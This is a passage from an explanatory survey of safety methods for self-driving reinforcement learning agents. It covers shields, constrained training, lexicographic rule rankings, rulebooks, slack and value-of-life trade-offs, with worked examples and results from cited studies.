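Keeping this distance also reduces the number of cars a road can carry. At 20 metres per second, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,170 cars per hour with 56.5-metre gaps, compared with 1,600 with two-second gaps. In busy traffic, other drivers will pull into the larger gap, and the car must then slow down to restore it.

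### Shields

A shield is a program that uses a model of the road to check each action the agent proposes. Before the drive, software can search the model for every situation from which the car can avoid a collision, whatever the other road users in the model do. During the drive, the shield permits only actions that keep the car in one of those situations.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle might brake at 5 metres per second squared, so that it needs 10 metres to stop, and choose a new action every half second. At 16 metres from the obstacle, the shield lets the car keep its speed, because it will still have 11 metres left at its next decision. At 11 metres, keeping its speed would leave 6, so the shield permits only braking.

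Old information makes this calculation unsafe. If the car's data about its surroundings is half a second old, an obstacle reported at 16 metres is only 11 metres away, so the shield must trigger braking when the reported distance is 16 metres. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, develops shields that allow for such delays and tests them in CARLA.

Some checks correct an action instead of rejecting it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a safety layer that finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the current cost is 0.3, the limit is 0.5, and each extra metre per second squared of acceleration adds 0.2. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the layer reduces this to 1. The layer learns a linear approximation of how actions affect cost, so its corrections can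 be wrong where that approximation is inaccurate.

Correcting an action can also be slow. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* warns that finding a safe replacement may take hundreds of attempts and can fail if the original action was far from safe. The system it describes therefore uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose nearly safe actions, which need less correction.

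### What the checks assume

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a check based on predictions for a car turning left at a junction without signs. The car could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. The check assumed that other cars would hold their speed, added a margin that grew with time, and removed any action that might bring the paths together.

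The agent had no collisions in 20,000 simulated training sessions, which by the 3/n rule is still consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 6,700. The formal guarantee is weaker. In Isele and colleagues' worked example, a margin equivalent to about 7.6 standard deviations of random error limits the chance that a vehicle leaves its predicted area to at most about 0.9 per cent. Guaranteeing one in a million by the same formula would require a margin of about 700 standard deviations. The true chance is probably far below the bound, because the formula assumes almost nothing about how the errors are distributed.

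It does assume that other drivers are not trying to cause a crash and tend to steer or brake to avoid danger. RSS also makes assumptions about drivers. If the front car in the earlier example hits a truck and stops instantly, a car 56.5 metres behind that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared will hit it at about 14 metres per second.

A check also depends on the car's sensors and cannot account for a pedestrian they have missed. Isele and colleagues estimate that a car needs about 5 seconds to enter a junction from a standstill, during which traffic at 25 miles per hour covers about 55 metres. The sensors must therefore detect vehicles at least that far away, and further if drivers exceed the speed limit.

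Finally, a check needs a safe action to fall back on. A car approaching a junction can wait, but one already crossing it may be safer if it keeps moving. Li and colleagues' shield for motorway merging replaces a dangerous lane change with slowing down, without checking whether another vehicle is close behind. If every action leads to a collision, a check that only separates safe actions from unsafe ones, like a flat crash penalty, gives the car no reason to choose the mildest impact. The designer then needs a way to rank the unsafe actions.

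The loss of progress is easier to observe. In one of Isele and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned more reward for keeping farther from other vehicles and lost 1 point for a timeout. Training moved many crossings to margins of around 20 metres but increased timeouts. The 20-second time limit started only when the check first found a safe moment to go, so it didn't count any earlier waiting. A larger fixed margin did much worse than the learned policies, which waited longer in light traffic and took smaller gaps in heavy traffic.

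### Constrained training against fixed rewards

Gao and colleagues compared limits with a fixed reward in a simulation of Duckietown, a model town for small robot cars. They tested one pair of agents with a fixed set of commands and another pair with continuous steering. The collision limit was 0.02 per session.

| Agent | Collision cost per session | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, fixed reward | 0.38 | 46.6 |
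| Fixed commands, limits | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Continuous, fixed reward | 0.34 | 51.3 |
| Continuous, limits | 0.05 | 62.4 |

The agents with limits collided less and drove further, so they did not avoid collisions by standing still. But they exceeded the collision limit by factors of 8.5 and 2.5. The results also come from only two random seeds, and a better-tuned fixed reward might have reduced the difference.

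Zheng and Gu report a larger difference for two cars merging in a simulator. Their algorithm considers only actions whose predicted future cost is below a threshold. After training had settled, its collision rate was zero, compared with about 10 per cent for a similar algorithm without the limit. On a harder racetrack task, they tested a different algorithm, which uses Lagrange multipliers. The algorithms they compared it with, two of which also used constraints, could not reach a very high safety rate.

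Li and colleagues' merging experiment separates the effect of a limit from the effect of a shield. They trained agents in medium traffic and tested each version in 400 sessions at three traffic densities. The table gives the results in dense traffic, with collision counts calculated from the published rates. A session is successful if the agent reaches the goal with a total cost below 0.5.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Time to merge |
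|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or shield | 94.5% | 4 | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
| Limit | 97.2% | 1 | 0.23 | 12.08 s |
| Limit and shield | 98.3% | 4 | 0.02 | 12.33 s |
| Limit, shield and improved return estimates | 99.0% | 1 | 0.02 | 11.87 s |

The shield greatly reduced the average cost, which includes risky situations as well as collisions. Together, the limit and shield added about 0.7 seconds to the merge. Over all three densities, the versions had 9, 5, 8 and 5 collisions in 1,200 sessions, which is too few to rank them. An agent trained with PPO and no limit had 11, although its average cost was about as low as the full system's. Collisions still happened with the shield in place, so its predictions must sometimes have been wrong or its replacement actions unsafe.

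*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods in CARLA. For their own method, the researchers wrote traffic rules in a formal logic that can express order in time, such as a rule to stop at a red light until it turns green. A monitor turns each violation into a cost, and the Lagrangian method limits the total.

| Method | Collision rate | Route completion |
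|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% |
| Emergency braking override | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 1.0% |
| Shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 7.2% |
| Lagrangian limit | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% |
| Logic rules, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| Logic rules, looser limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |

The override, which brakes hard when it detects danger, had the highest collision rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its sudden stops, which suggests that braking is not always a safe replacement. The other differences are hard to interpret because each result comes from three random seeds, the margins overlap, and no agent in the table completed a quarter of its route. Training lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 300 million samples for CaRL. In a further test, an agent with a loose limit on collisions alone and no logic rules completed 26.9 per cent of the route, with a collision rate of 0.193.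 That result varied widely between seeds, but it leaves the benefit of the logic rules uncertain.

An agent can also keep its costs low by driving less. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming added a small reward based on CLIP's scores for desirable driving. The share of sessions with costs above four times the limit fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But the share with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2 to 28.6 per cent, so part of the improvement may have come from agents that barely drove. In the easiest setting, the same addition raised the share of very costly sessions from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent.

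The pattern was clearer on the simulated racetrack. None of the agents completed even the first of seven stages in 1,000 test sessions, and average cost rose almost in step with the distance driven. The agents with the lowest costs were mostly those that had moved the least.

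## Goals ranked by priority

A limit on risk works only if the designer knows what level of safety the agent can reach, and a hard check gives no way to choose between actions that all fail it. Ranking the goals avoids both problems. The agent does as well as it can on its most important goal and uses the next goal only to choose between options that are equal on the first. Such a ranking is called a lexicographic objective because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

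Suppose a cyclist has stopped in the car's lane, and the planner compares three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Impact speed | Distance over the lane line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 0 | 20 s |

If the designer ranks collisions first, lane keeping second and delay third, carrying on is ruled out because the car would hit the cyclist. Crossing the line and waiting both avoid a collision, but only waiting keeps the car in its lane, so the car waits. If it is too late to stop, the car crosses the line. A weighted sum could lead to a different choice. With penalties of 1 point for each m/s of impact speed, 10 for each metre over the line and 1 for each second of delay, carrying on loses 4 points, crossing loses 8 and waiting loses 20, so the car would hit the cyclist.

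Under a lexicographic order, no gain on a lower-ranked goal can justify a loss on a higher-ranked one. This protects the cyclist, but the rule is just as strict when the higher-ranked goal is minor. Under the same ranking, the car would wait twenty minutes to avoid crossing the line by a centimetre.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, proposed a more flexible kind of ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive breaks a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A pass/fail rule for a speed limit gives the car no reason to slow down once it has broken the limit. A better rule counts the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplies them by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy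 transferred to their bodies. Unlike a flat crash penalty, this rule gives the car a reason to brake before an impact it cannot avoid.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. The order can be partial, so two rules may have equal rank or no ranking relative to each other. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-priority rule less badly. When every rule has its own place in a single ranking, this orders drives lexicographically.

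Censi and colleagues work through a car that meets an obstacle in its lane, which could be the stopped cyclist.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, while lane keeping and clearance are not ranked against each other. Trajectory a is then the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Trajectories b and c are not comparable, so either would be acceptable. If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past in its lane, and if clearance ranks higher, the car moves over.

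When a car passes a cyclist and the next lane is empty, moving over is clearly safer. If the designer wrongly ranks staying in lane above leaving the cyclist enough room, the car will pass too close every time, even when crossing the line by a few centimetres would be enough. If the rules were weighted instead of ranked, a badly chosen weight would cause the same mistake only when the two violations were of certain sizes.

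The right order can also depend on the place. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on rulebooks, offers its rankings only as reference baselines because different driving contexts need different priorities. It also proposes a method for adjusting them using data. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with traffic may both increase the risk of an accident, so a fixed ranking of the two is hard to defend. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave priorities to national regulation, informed by public debate.

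Splitting a rule can also change the outcome. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They split the collision rule by fault and give avoiding collisions the car causes priority over avoiding those others cause, so the car stays in its lane. They say this captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. By itself, though, this ranking would also make the car accept a severe collision caused by someone else to avoid a scrape that would be its own fault.

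Developers can still use weighted sums in a rulebook by merging rules of equal rank with positive weights, which sets an exchange rate between those rules. They can also add a new rule at the lowest priority without reversing any earlier preference. But a newly discovered safety rule belongs near the top, where it can reverse choices they have already tested.

### Slack

A planner can apply a ranking in three steps:

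1. It finds the best result that any option achieves on the top goal.
2. It keeps every option whose result is within a set distance of the best. This distance is the slack.
3. It repeats the process for the next goal, using only the options it has kept.

With zero slack, lower goals rarely matter. A neural network might estimate the crash risk of two actions as 0.0010000 and 0.0010001. The difference is probably noise, but it determines which action the planner picks, regardless of progress or comfort. A more basic problem is that driving always carries some risk of a crash, so if a parked car carries none, a planner that puts crash risk strictly first will never start driving.

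Slack fixes both problems by letting the agent ignore small differences in risk. It also lets the agent take extra risk, up to the size of the slack, for any gain on a lower goal, however small. Suppose the slack is a crash risk of 0.001 and a car at a junction has three options.

| Option | Crash risk | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 m |
| Creep forward | 0.0006 | 10 m |
| Go | 0.0012 | 30 m |

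Going is too risky compared with waiting, so the car creeps forward. If something rules out waiting, creeping becomes the safest option. The extra risk of going is now within the slack, and going makes more progress, so the car goes. Removing the safest option therefore makes the car switch from creeping to going, which is twice as risky. Comparing the options in pairs doesn't help, because creeping beats waiting, going beats creeping and waiting beats going.

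The slack also resets at every decision, so an agent that uses all of it at each of a hundred junctions has about a 10 per cent chance of crashing at least once.

### Learning several goals in order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built two families of learning algorithms on this idea. The value-based family learns a separate prediction of the return for each goal. To choose an action, the agent filters the available actions goal by goal, using the slack, and picks at random from those that remain. It also applies the filter when it learns. Its prediction for goal i moves towards

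R_i + γ_i × max Q_i(s′, a′)

where R_i is the reward just received for that goal, γ_i is the discount factor, and Q_i(s′, a′) is the predicted return from action a′ in the next situation. The maximum covers only the actions that higher-priority goals permit. The prediction for progress therefore does not count on a future shortcut that the safety goal would rule out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. There must be finitely many situations and actions, and the agent must keep trying every action in every situation. The slack must be greater than zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. This presumably means the smallest nonzero gap, since otherwise the condition would exclude exact ties. The designer generally cannot know that gap in advance.

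They also give a weaker guarantee for any slack τ. The policy's eventual loss on each of the top two goals is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can be up to 100 times the slack. If each crash carries a penalty of 1, a slack of 0.001 could add as many as 0.1 crashes to the expected discounted total. To guarantee an increase of no more than 0.0001, the slack would have to be at most 0.000001.

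Choosing the slack is very difficult for rare catastrophes because it must be larger than the noise in the estimates but smaller than any difference in risk that matters. In the earlier example, it took about 12 million sessions per policy to distinguish a crash rate of one in a million from two in a million, so no slack is suitable for an agent with less experience than that.

The guarantee does not cover the third goal or any below it, because more slack can allow an action that does well on the second goal but arbitrarily badly on the third.

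Skalse and colleagues suggest shrinking the slack slowly during training. If it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the agent may wrongly discard one of two equally good actions. They also suggest setting the slack as a share of the best value, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the scale of the reward. For crash risk, a proportional slack would allow more added risk in situations that are already dangerous. A slack of 10 per cent allows an extra risk of 0.01 when the safest action has a risk of 0.1, but only 0.0001 when the safest action has a risk of 0.001.

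The policy-based algorithms use Lagrange multipliers. They first improve the top goal, then improve the second without letting the first fall more than the slack below the level it has reached. This resembles constrained training, except that the algorithms find the limit themselves.

### Comparison with constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods in three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. Their algorithms minimised cost first and then maximised reward. The constrained methods had to stay within limits, such as a cap on average cost.

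In the first task, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. All the lexicographic algorithms and two of the constrained methods learned fairly safe policies. Of these, the value-based lexicographic algorithm earned the most reward, while the policy-based ones reduced the cost more aggressively but earned less reward.

In the second task, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moves it in 10 per cent of steps. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward, probably because the pushes make any route near an unsafe square somewhat risky, so the safety goal can rule out every route to the destination. The policy-based algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than either.

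The third task was driving through a busy intersection in highway-env, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a cost of 1 per collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as a random agent but still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve on its first goal at least improves on its second. In a real car this would be reckless, because if the agent can't tell which actions are more dangerous, they all pass the safety filter and it pursues its destination as though safety were not a goal. A designer who wants the car to stay parked in that case needs a separate limit on risk.

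Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier methods for two reasons. Those that filter a list of actions cannot handle continuous steering and acceleration, and those that use constrained optimisation still trade the goals against each other while they learn. Their own method learns the goals one at a time, starting with the highest. For each goal, it identifies all the actions within the slack, which they call the action indifference space, and the next goal may use only those actions. The combined value of an action is

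Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a)

where c_i is 1 if goal i permits the action and 0 if it does not. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, a forbidden action has a value of minus infinity, and the lowest goal decides among the rest. Developers can also reuse what the agent has learned about one goal in a new task. Rietz and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not cars.

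The filter, like a learned limit on risk, fails if the network underestimates an action's danger, and nothing lower in the ranking can then remove that action. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline learning, where the agent trains on recorded data. This avoids crashes during training, but the agent cannot learn about dangers missing from the recordings.

### One number that preserves the ranking

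Finite weights can also reproduce a ranking if each rule is pass or fail. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank trajectories in a way that, with three rules, amounts to giving 4 points for satisfying the top rule, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. A trajectory that satisfies only the top rule scores 4, and one that satisfies only the other two scores 3. Every combination of passes and failures has a different total, from 0 to 7, and the totals follow the priority order.

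They turn this into a reward for planning. For N rules, it is the sum over all the rules of

a^(N − i + 1) × step(ρ_i) + ρ_i / N

Here ρ_i is the margin by which the trajectory satisfies rule i, and is negative if the trajectory breaks it. The step function is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a is a number greater than 2. Each rule's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the rules below it. The last term breaks ties between trajectories that pass the same rules, provided that each ρ_i stays between −a/2 and a/2.

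Veer and colleagues' planner is faster because it solves two optimisation problems, while a planner that checks every combination of N rules may have to solve 2^N. It first builds a tree of 6⁵ = 7,776 rough trajectories and picks the one with the highest reward, which takes less than 0.04 seconds. It then refines that trajectory using the slope of the reward. The whole process runs about 7 to 10 times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) also uses rulebooks for real-time planning.

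Veer and colleagues have to replace the sudden step from fail to pass with a steep curve to calculate a slope, and this can reverse the ranking near the boundary. They set a to 2.01 for planning and illustrate the curve with a steepness of 30. With three rules and these settings, moving ρ₁ from −0.01 to 0.01 adds only about 1.2 of the top rule's 8.1 points, while satisfying the bottom rule adds up to 2. A trajectory that narrowly breaks the top rule can therefore outscore one that narrowly satisfies it.

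A larger problem is uncertainty. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows how other road users will move, and leave predictions to future work. If the planner instead averages the score over possible outcomes, the weights become ordinary exchange rates. Suppose one plan certainly satisfies the top rule and breaks the other two, for a score of 4. Another satisfies the lower two rules but breaks the top one with probability p, so its expected score is

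4 × (1 − p) + 3 = 7 − 4p

The second plan scores higher whenever p is below 75 per cent.

| What the riskier plan gains | Points gained | Highest chance of breaking the top rule that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Third rule | 1 | 25% |
| Second rule | 2 | 50% |
| Both | 3 | 75% |

If the top rule forbids collisions, averaging this score permits a much higher crash risk than most of the weighted rewards discussed earlier. The designer would have to raise the top weight from 4 to 30,000 to reduce the acceptable risk from 75 per cent to one in 10,000. The new weight is the break-even penalty when m is 3 points and q is 0.0001.

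Long rulebooks need very large weights even when outcomes are certain. With 20 rules and a = 2.01, the top rule has a weight of about 1.2 million and the bottom rule has a weight of about 2. A network that learned to predict such a sum would have the noise problem described earlier for large crash penalties.

### Ranking risks instead of outcomes

A planner can keep the priority order under uncertainty if it calculates a separate risk for each rule and ranks the risks. Wongpiromsarn does this in risk-aware rulebooks. Each rule has its own risk measure, such as the average violation, the worst case or CVaR, and a threshold γ. The planner compares trajectories by

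max(risk − γ, 0)

so all risks below the threshold count as equal. Slack depends on the best option available, but this threshold is a fixed amount. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences never run in a circle, as they did in the junction example.

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Whatever the car does, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will step into the road. Slowing at all adds a 0.9 per cent chance that someone will cross because they think the car is giving way, and braking harder than 3 metres per second squared adds another 1 per cent. The collision rule measures the square of the impact speed.

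| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Speed² at impact | Average speed² | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 | lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision less violent but ten times as likely, so by the average it is the worst choice. The ranking puts collisions first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not comparable. The choice still depends on the risk measure and the thresholds:

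- If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car keeps going.
- With any lower tolerance, it brakes to a stop or moves over, depending on whether the lane-keeping threshold allows 1 metre.
- If the designer uses the worst case and tolerates a squared speed of 175, the car slows gently.

The first result is uncomfortable because the car could avoid the collision by moving over a metre. It stays in its lane because its risk is already below the threshold and moving over would break the lane-keeping rule. The threshold works as a budget, like a limit in constrained training, but the two differ when no trajectory meets the threshold. The constrained problem then has no solution, while the rulebook chooses the trajectory that exceeds the threshold by the least. The example leaves out oncoming traffic, although in the Romanian incident that inspired it, a Tesla swerved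 to avoid a fallen pedestrian and hit an oncoming car.

A later paper turns risk-aware rulebooks into a method for choosing a whole policy. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, describes each policy by a few adjustable numbers and divides the range of possible values into boxes. The algorithm measures the risk of the policy at the centre of each box. If the risk cannot change faster than a known rate L, every policy in the box has a risk within

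L × (distance from the centre to the farthest corner)

of the measured value. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain a best policy for the top rule, divides the others into smaller boxes, and passes what remains to the next rule. It can stop at any time and report an upper limit on how far each result may be from the best possible. In effect, it calculates the slack that its own imprecision introduces.

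Wongpiromsarn tests the method on an artificial problem with a known answer and on simulated highway merging, with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. One practical weakness is that halving the width of every box doubles the number of boxes for each adjustable parameter, so a policy with five parameters needs 32 times as many. Another is that the limits are valid only if the measured risks are accurate. If the risk of a rare collision is estimated from too few simulated drives, the algorithm can certify the wrong policy.

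### A driving agent with preordered objectives

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of priorities in a learned driving agent. Its agent ranks five objectives: safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk (such as keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The paper warns that an agent with a strict ranking may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up standing still, so it adds slack to the ranking through a tolerance ε.

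For each objective, the network predicts several quantiles of the return from every action. A quantile is a value that the return exceeds with a given probability, such as 90 per cent. The agent compares actions by a measure called quantile dominance. It finds the best return that any action offers at each quantile, then calculates each action's average shortfall from these values. If the shortfalls of two actions differ by more than ε, the agent prefers the action with the smaller shortfall. Otherwise, it compares them on the next objective.

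The table shows an invented example for the safety objective, after the method has rescaled the predictions.

| Action | Bad outcome | Middling outcome | Good outcome | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Go | −1.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Best of the two | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | |

The shortfalls differ by about 0.37, so the agent waits if ε is 0.2. If ε is 0.4, the two actions count as equally safe, and the agent will probably go because that makes more progress.

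Quantile dominance appears to reduce to a comparison of averages, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as a comparison of whole distributions. In the example, the mean returns are −0.07 and −0.43, which also differ by 0.37. The differences match because both shortfalls are measured from the same best values, which cancel when the agent subtracts one shortfall from the other. So unless the rescaling treats the quantiles differently, a rare disaster counts only as much as it changes the mean. Because of the rescaling, ε also does not correspond to a fixed crash risk.

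The team trained agents in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights or signs, then tested them on three new intersections. Each agent received camera and laser-scanner data and chose a target speed and a sideways position, which a planner turned into a trajectory. The main baseline used the same kind of network (IQN) as the ranked agent but combined the objectives into a weighted sum. An ensemble version had as many outputs as the ranked agent, to check whether a larger network explained the results. A third baseline learned the objectives separately but averaged them to choose an action. The team trained each agent with three random seeds and tested it three times per seed.

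| Agent | Collisions, medium traffic | Success, medium traffic | Collisions, dense traffic | Success, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 24.8% | 73.7% | 53.8% ± 16.3 | 43.4% |
| Ensemble, weighted sum | 27.2% | 70.4% | 48.5% ± 15.6 | 49.8% |
| Separate objectives, averaged | 40.3% | 59.4% | 60.4% ± 4.5 | 39.1% |
| Ranked, ε = 0.4 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 51.2% ± 4.4 | 45.5% |
| Ranked, ε = 0.2 | 17.5% | 81.6% | 35.3% ± 4.5 | 63.7% |
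| Ranked, ε = 0.2, only when choosing actions | 13.6% | 81.6% | 33.5% ± 4.5 | 61.2% |

The ranked agent with the smaller tolerance did much better than the weighted baselines, and its results varied less. Network size does not explain the difference, since the ensemble had the same number of outputs. But the choice of tolerance mattered about as much as the ranking. In dense traffic, the ranked agent with the larger tolerance (ε = 0.4) collided about as often as the baselines. Abouelazm and colleagues tested only these two values, so it is unclear how much further the tolerance could fall before the agent stopped moving. Different weights might also have improved the baselines.

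The last two rows compare an agent that applies the ranking only when choosing actions with one that also applies it during training, when predicting future returns. The team calls the second version its best because of its success rate. At all three traffic densities, that version's success rate was at least as high as the first's, but it also had more collisions, even though safety is the top objective. It left the road less often, but its combined rate of collisions and road departures was still slightly higher. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the team picked its best version by success rate, which reflects progress, although the agent's own ranking puts safety first.

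The experiment also tested a partial ranking, which placed risk and lane keeping below safety and above progress but did not rank them against each other. The agent collided in 34.3 per cent of dense-traffic tests when this ranking was applied during training, about the same as with a complete ranking, and in 45.3 per cent when it was not. A designer who cannot decide between two middle-ranking goals may therefore lose little by leaving them unranked, if the agent trains with the same order it will use on the road. All of these agents still crashed in about a third or more of dense-traffic tests, so ranking safety first was not enough to teach them to avoid collisions.

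## Which harms may be traded, and at what rate

To set weights, limits or rankings, a designer must decide how bad a death is compared with a delay or a dented door. On one view, every harm can be traded against others at a finite rate, and a driving agent should use the same rates everywhere. On another, no amount of convenience can justify a risk to life. Risk poses problems for both views, and neither settles who should bear it.

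### The continuity axiom

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes: arriving on time is best, arriving five seconds late is slightly worse, and killing a pedestrian is far worse. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory is the assumption that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. There must be a chance r of killing the pedestrian so small that the person is indifferent between taking it and arriving late. If U is the value of an outcome, then

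(1 − r) × U(on time) + r × U(death) = U(late)

which rearranges to

U(on time) − U(death) = (1/r) × (U(on time) − U(late))

The death is therefore 1/r times as bad as the delay. Arriving late is worse than arriving on time, so the chance r can be tiny but not zero, and a death is always a finite number of times as bad as a delay. The indifference test for crash penalties uses the same equation, with parking as the middle outcome.

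John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who accepts this axiom and three others can give each outcome a single number and rank gambles by their expected value. The other axioms are completeness (any two gambles can be compared), transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and independence (mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third does not change which is better).

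There is also a practical argument for trading delay against risk at the same rate everywhere. Suppose a car waits five seconds at one junction to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of a death, but does not wait five seconds at another to remove a risk of one in 10 million. Waiting only at the second junction would cause the same delay and reduce the remaining risk by 99 per cent. Inconsistent rates leave avoidable risk whenever an agent could move its caution to where it does more good.

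### A reward in money

Knox and colleagues propose a reward measured in money. Repairs, fuel and fares already have prices. For deaths, the standard figure is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. The 2026 update to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

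At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The US Coast Guard warns its economists that such a figure is not the worth of a specific person's life and should not be the sole test of whether a regulation is justified.

The table shows what this price implies if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, which is an assumption made for the example.

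| Time saved | Value | Risk of one death with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.8 cents | 1 in 510 million |
| 1 minute | 33 cents | 1 in 43 million |
| 10 minutes | $3.33 | 1 in 4.3 million |

Published rewards are far from these rates. With most of its route left, an agent trained on CaRL's reward gains by accepting a 32 per cent risk of a collision to avoid a five-second wait. If one crash in 190 is fatal, as the American crash rates quoted earlier imply, the agent is accepting about a one-in-600 chance of a death, roughly 860,000 times the risk in the first row.

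Putting a price on death also lets the car make trips that carry some risk of it. At $14.2 million per death and one fatal crash per 100 million miles, with one death in each, the risk of death costs 14.2 cents a mile. A ten-mile trip is worth making if its benefits exceed $1.42 plus the other costs.

The method's weakness is that it measures what people would pay to protect themselves, but a passenger in a hurry may put a pedestrian at risk who gains nothing from the time saved. Knox and colleagues say a reward should reflect the interests of everyone affected, including passengers, taxi companies, regulators, nearby pedestrians and residents. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward does so.

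### What strict priority gives up and keeps

Someone who thinks no number of short delays could justify a death has to reject the continuity axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out the consequences in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs* (not the CARLA study with the same short title). Their Safety First axiom describes an outcome so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it.

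If killing a pedestrian is such an outcome, the chance r in the earlier equation does not exist, because no level of risk makes arriving on time and arriving late equally good. Arriving on time is better if it carries no risk of a death and worse if it carries any.

Representing such preferences takes two numbers per outcome. A safe outcome of ordinary value u becomes (0, u) and the catastrophe becomes (−1, 0). The average of the first number over a gamble is minus the probability of catastrophe. The agent compares options by this average and uses the average of the second number only to break ties. This builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that expected utility can represent preferences that violate continuity if utilities are lists of numbers compared in order.

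Completeness, transitivity and independence still hold. As with ordinary rewards, a problem with finitely many situations and actions also has a fixed policy that is best from every starting situation and never chooses at random. In constrained training, however, the best policy may have to randomise, like the agent that hurried in about 10 per cent of its sessions, and may depend on where drives tend to start.

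The proof requires later consequences to count for less than earlier ones on every goal. Under Safety First, a catastrophe has full weight whenever it happens, so the theorem as stated does not apply. The conclusion should still hold for drives with a fixed time limit if the agent's input includes the time left, because a planner can then work backwards from the end.

Under the axioms, a car also gets no credit for driving well before a catastrophe. If it drives perfectly for half its route and then kills someone, it scores (−1, 0), the same as a car that kills someone at the first junction. Under most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested, a car that crashed halfway kept about half its points for progress.

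Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. They compare methods using an agent that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. With a weighted penalty, the best path cuts through the region to save distance, while a strict ranking or a limit of zero sends the agent around it. Unlike public roads, this example has a completely safe path.

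### The car that never leaves

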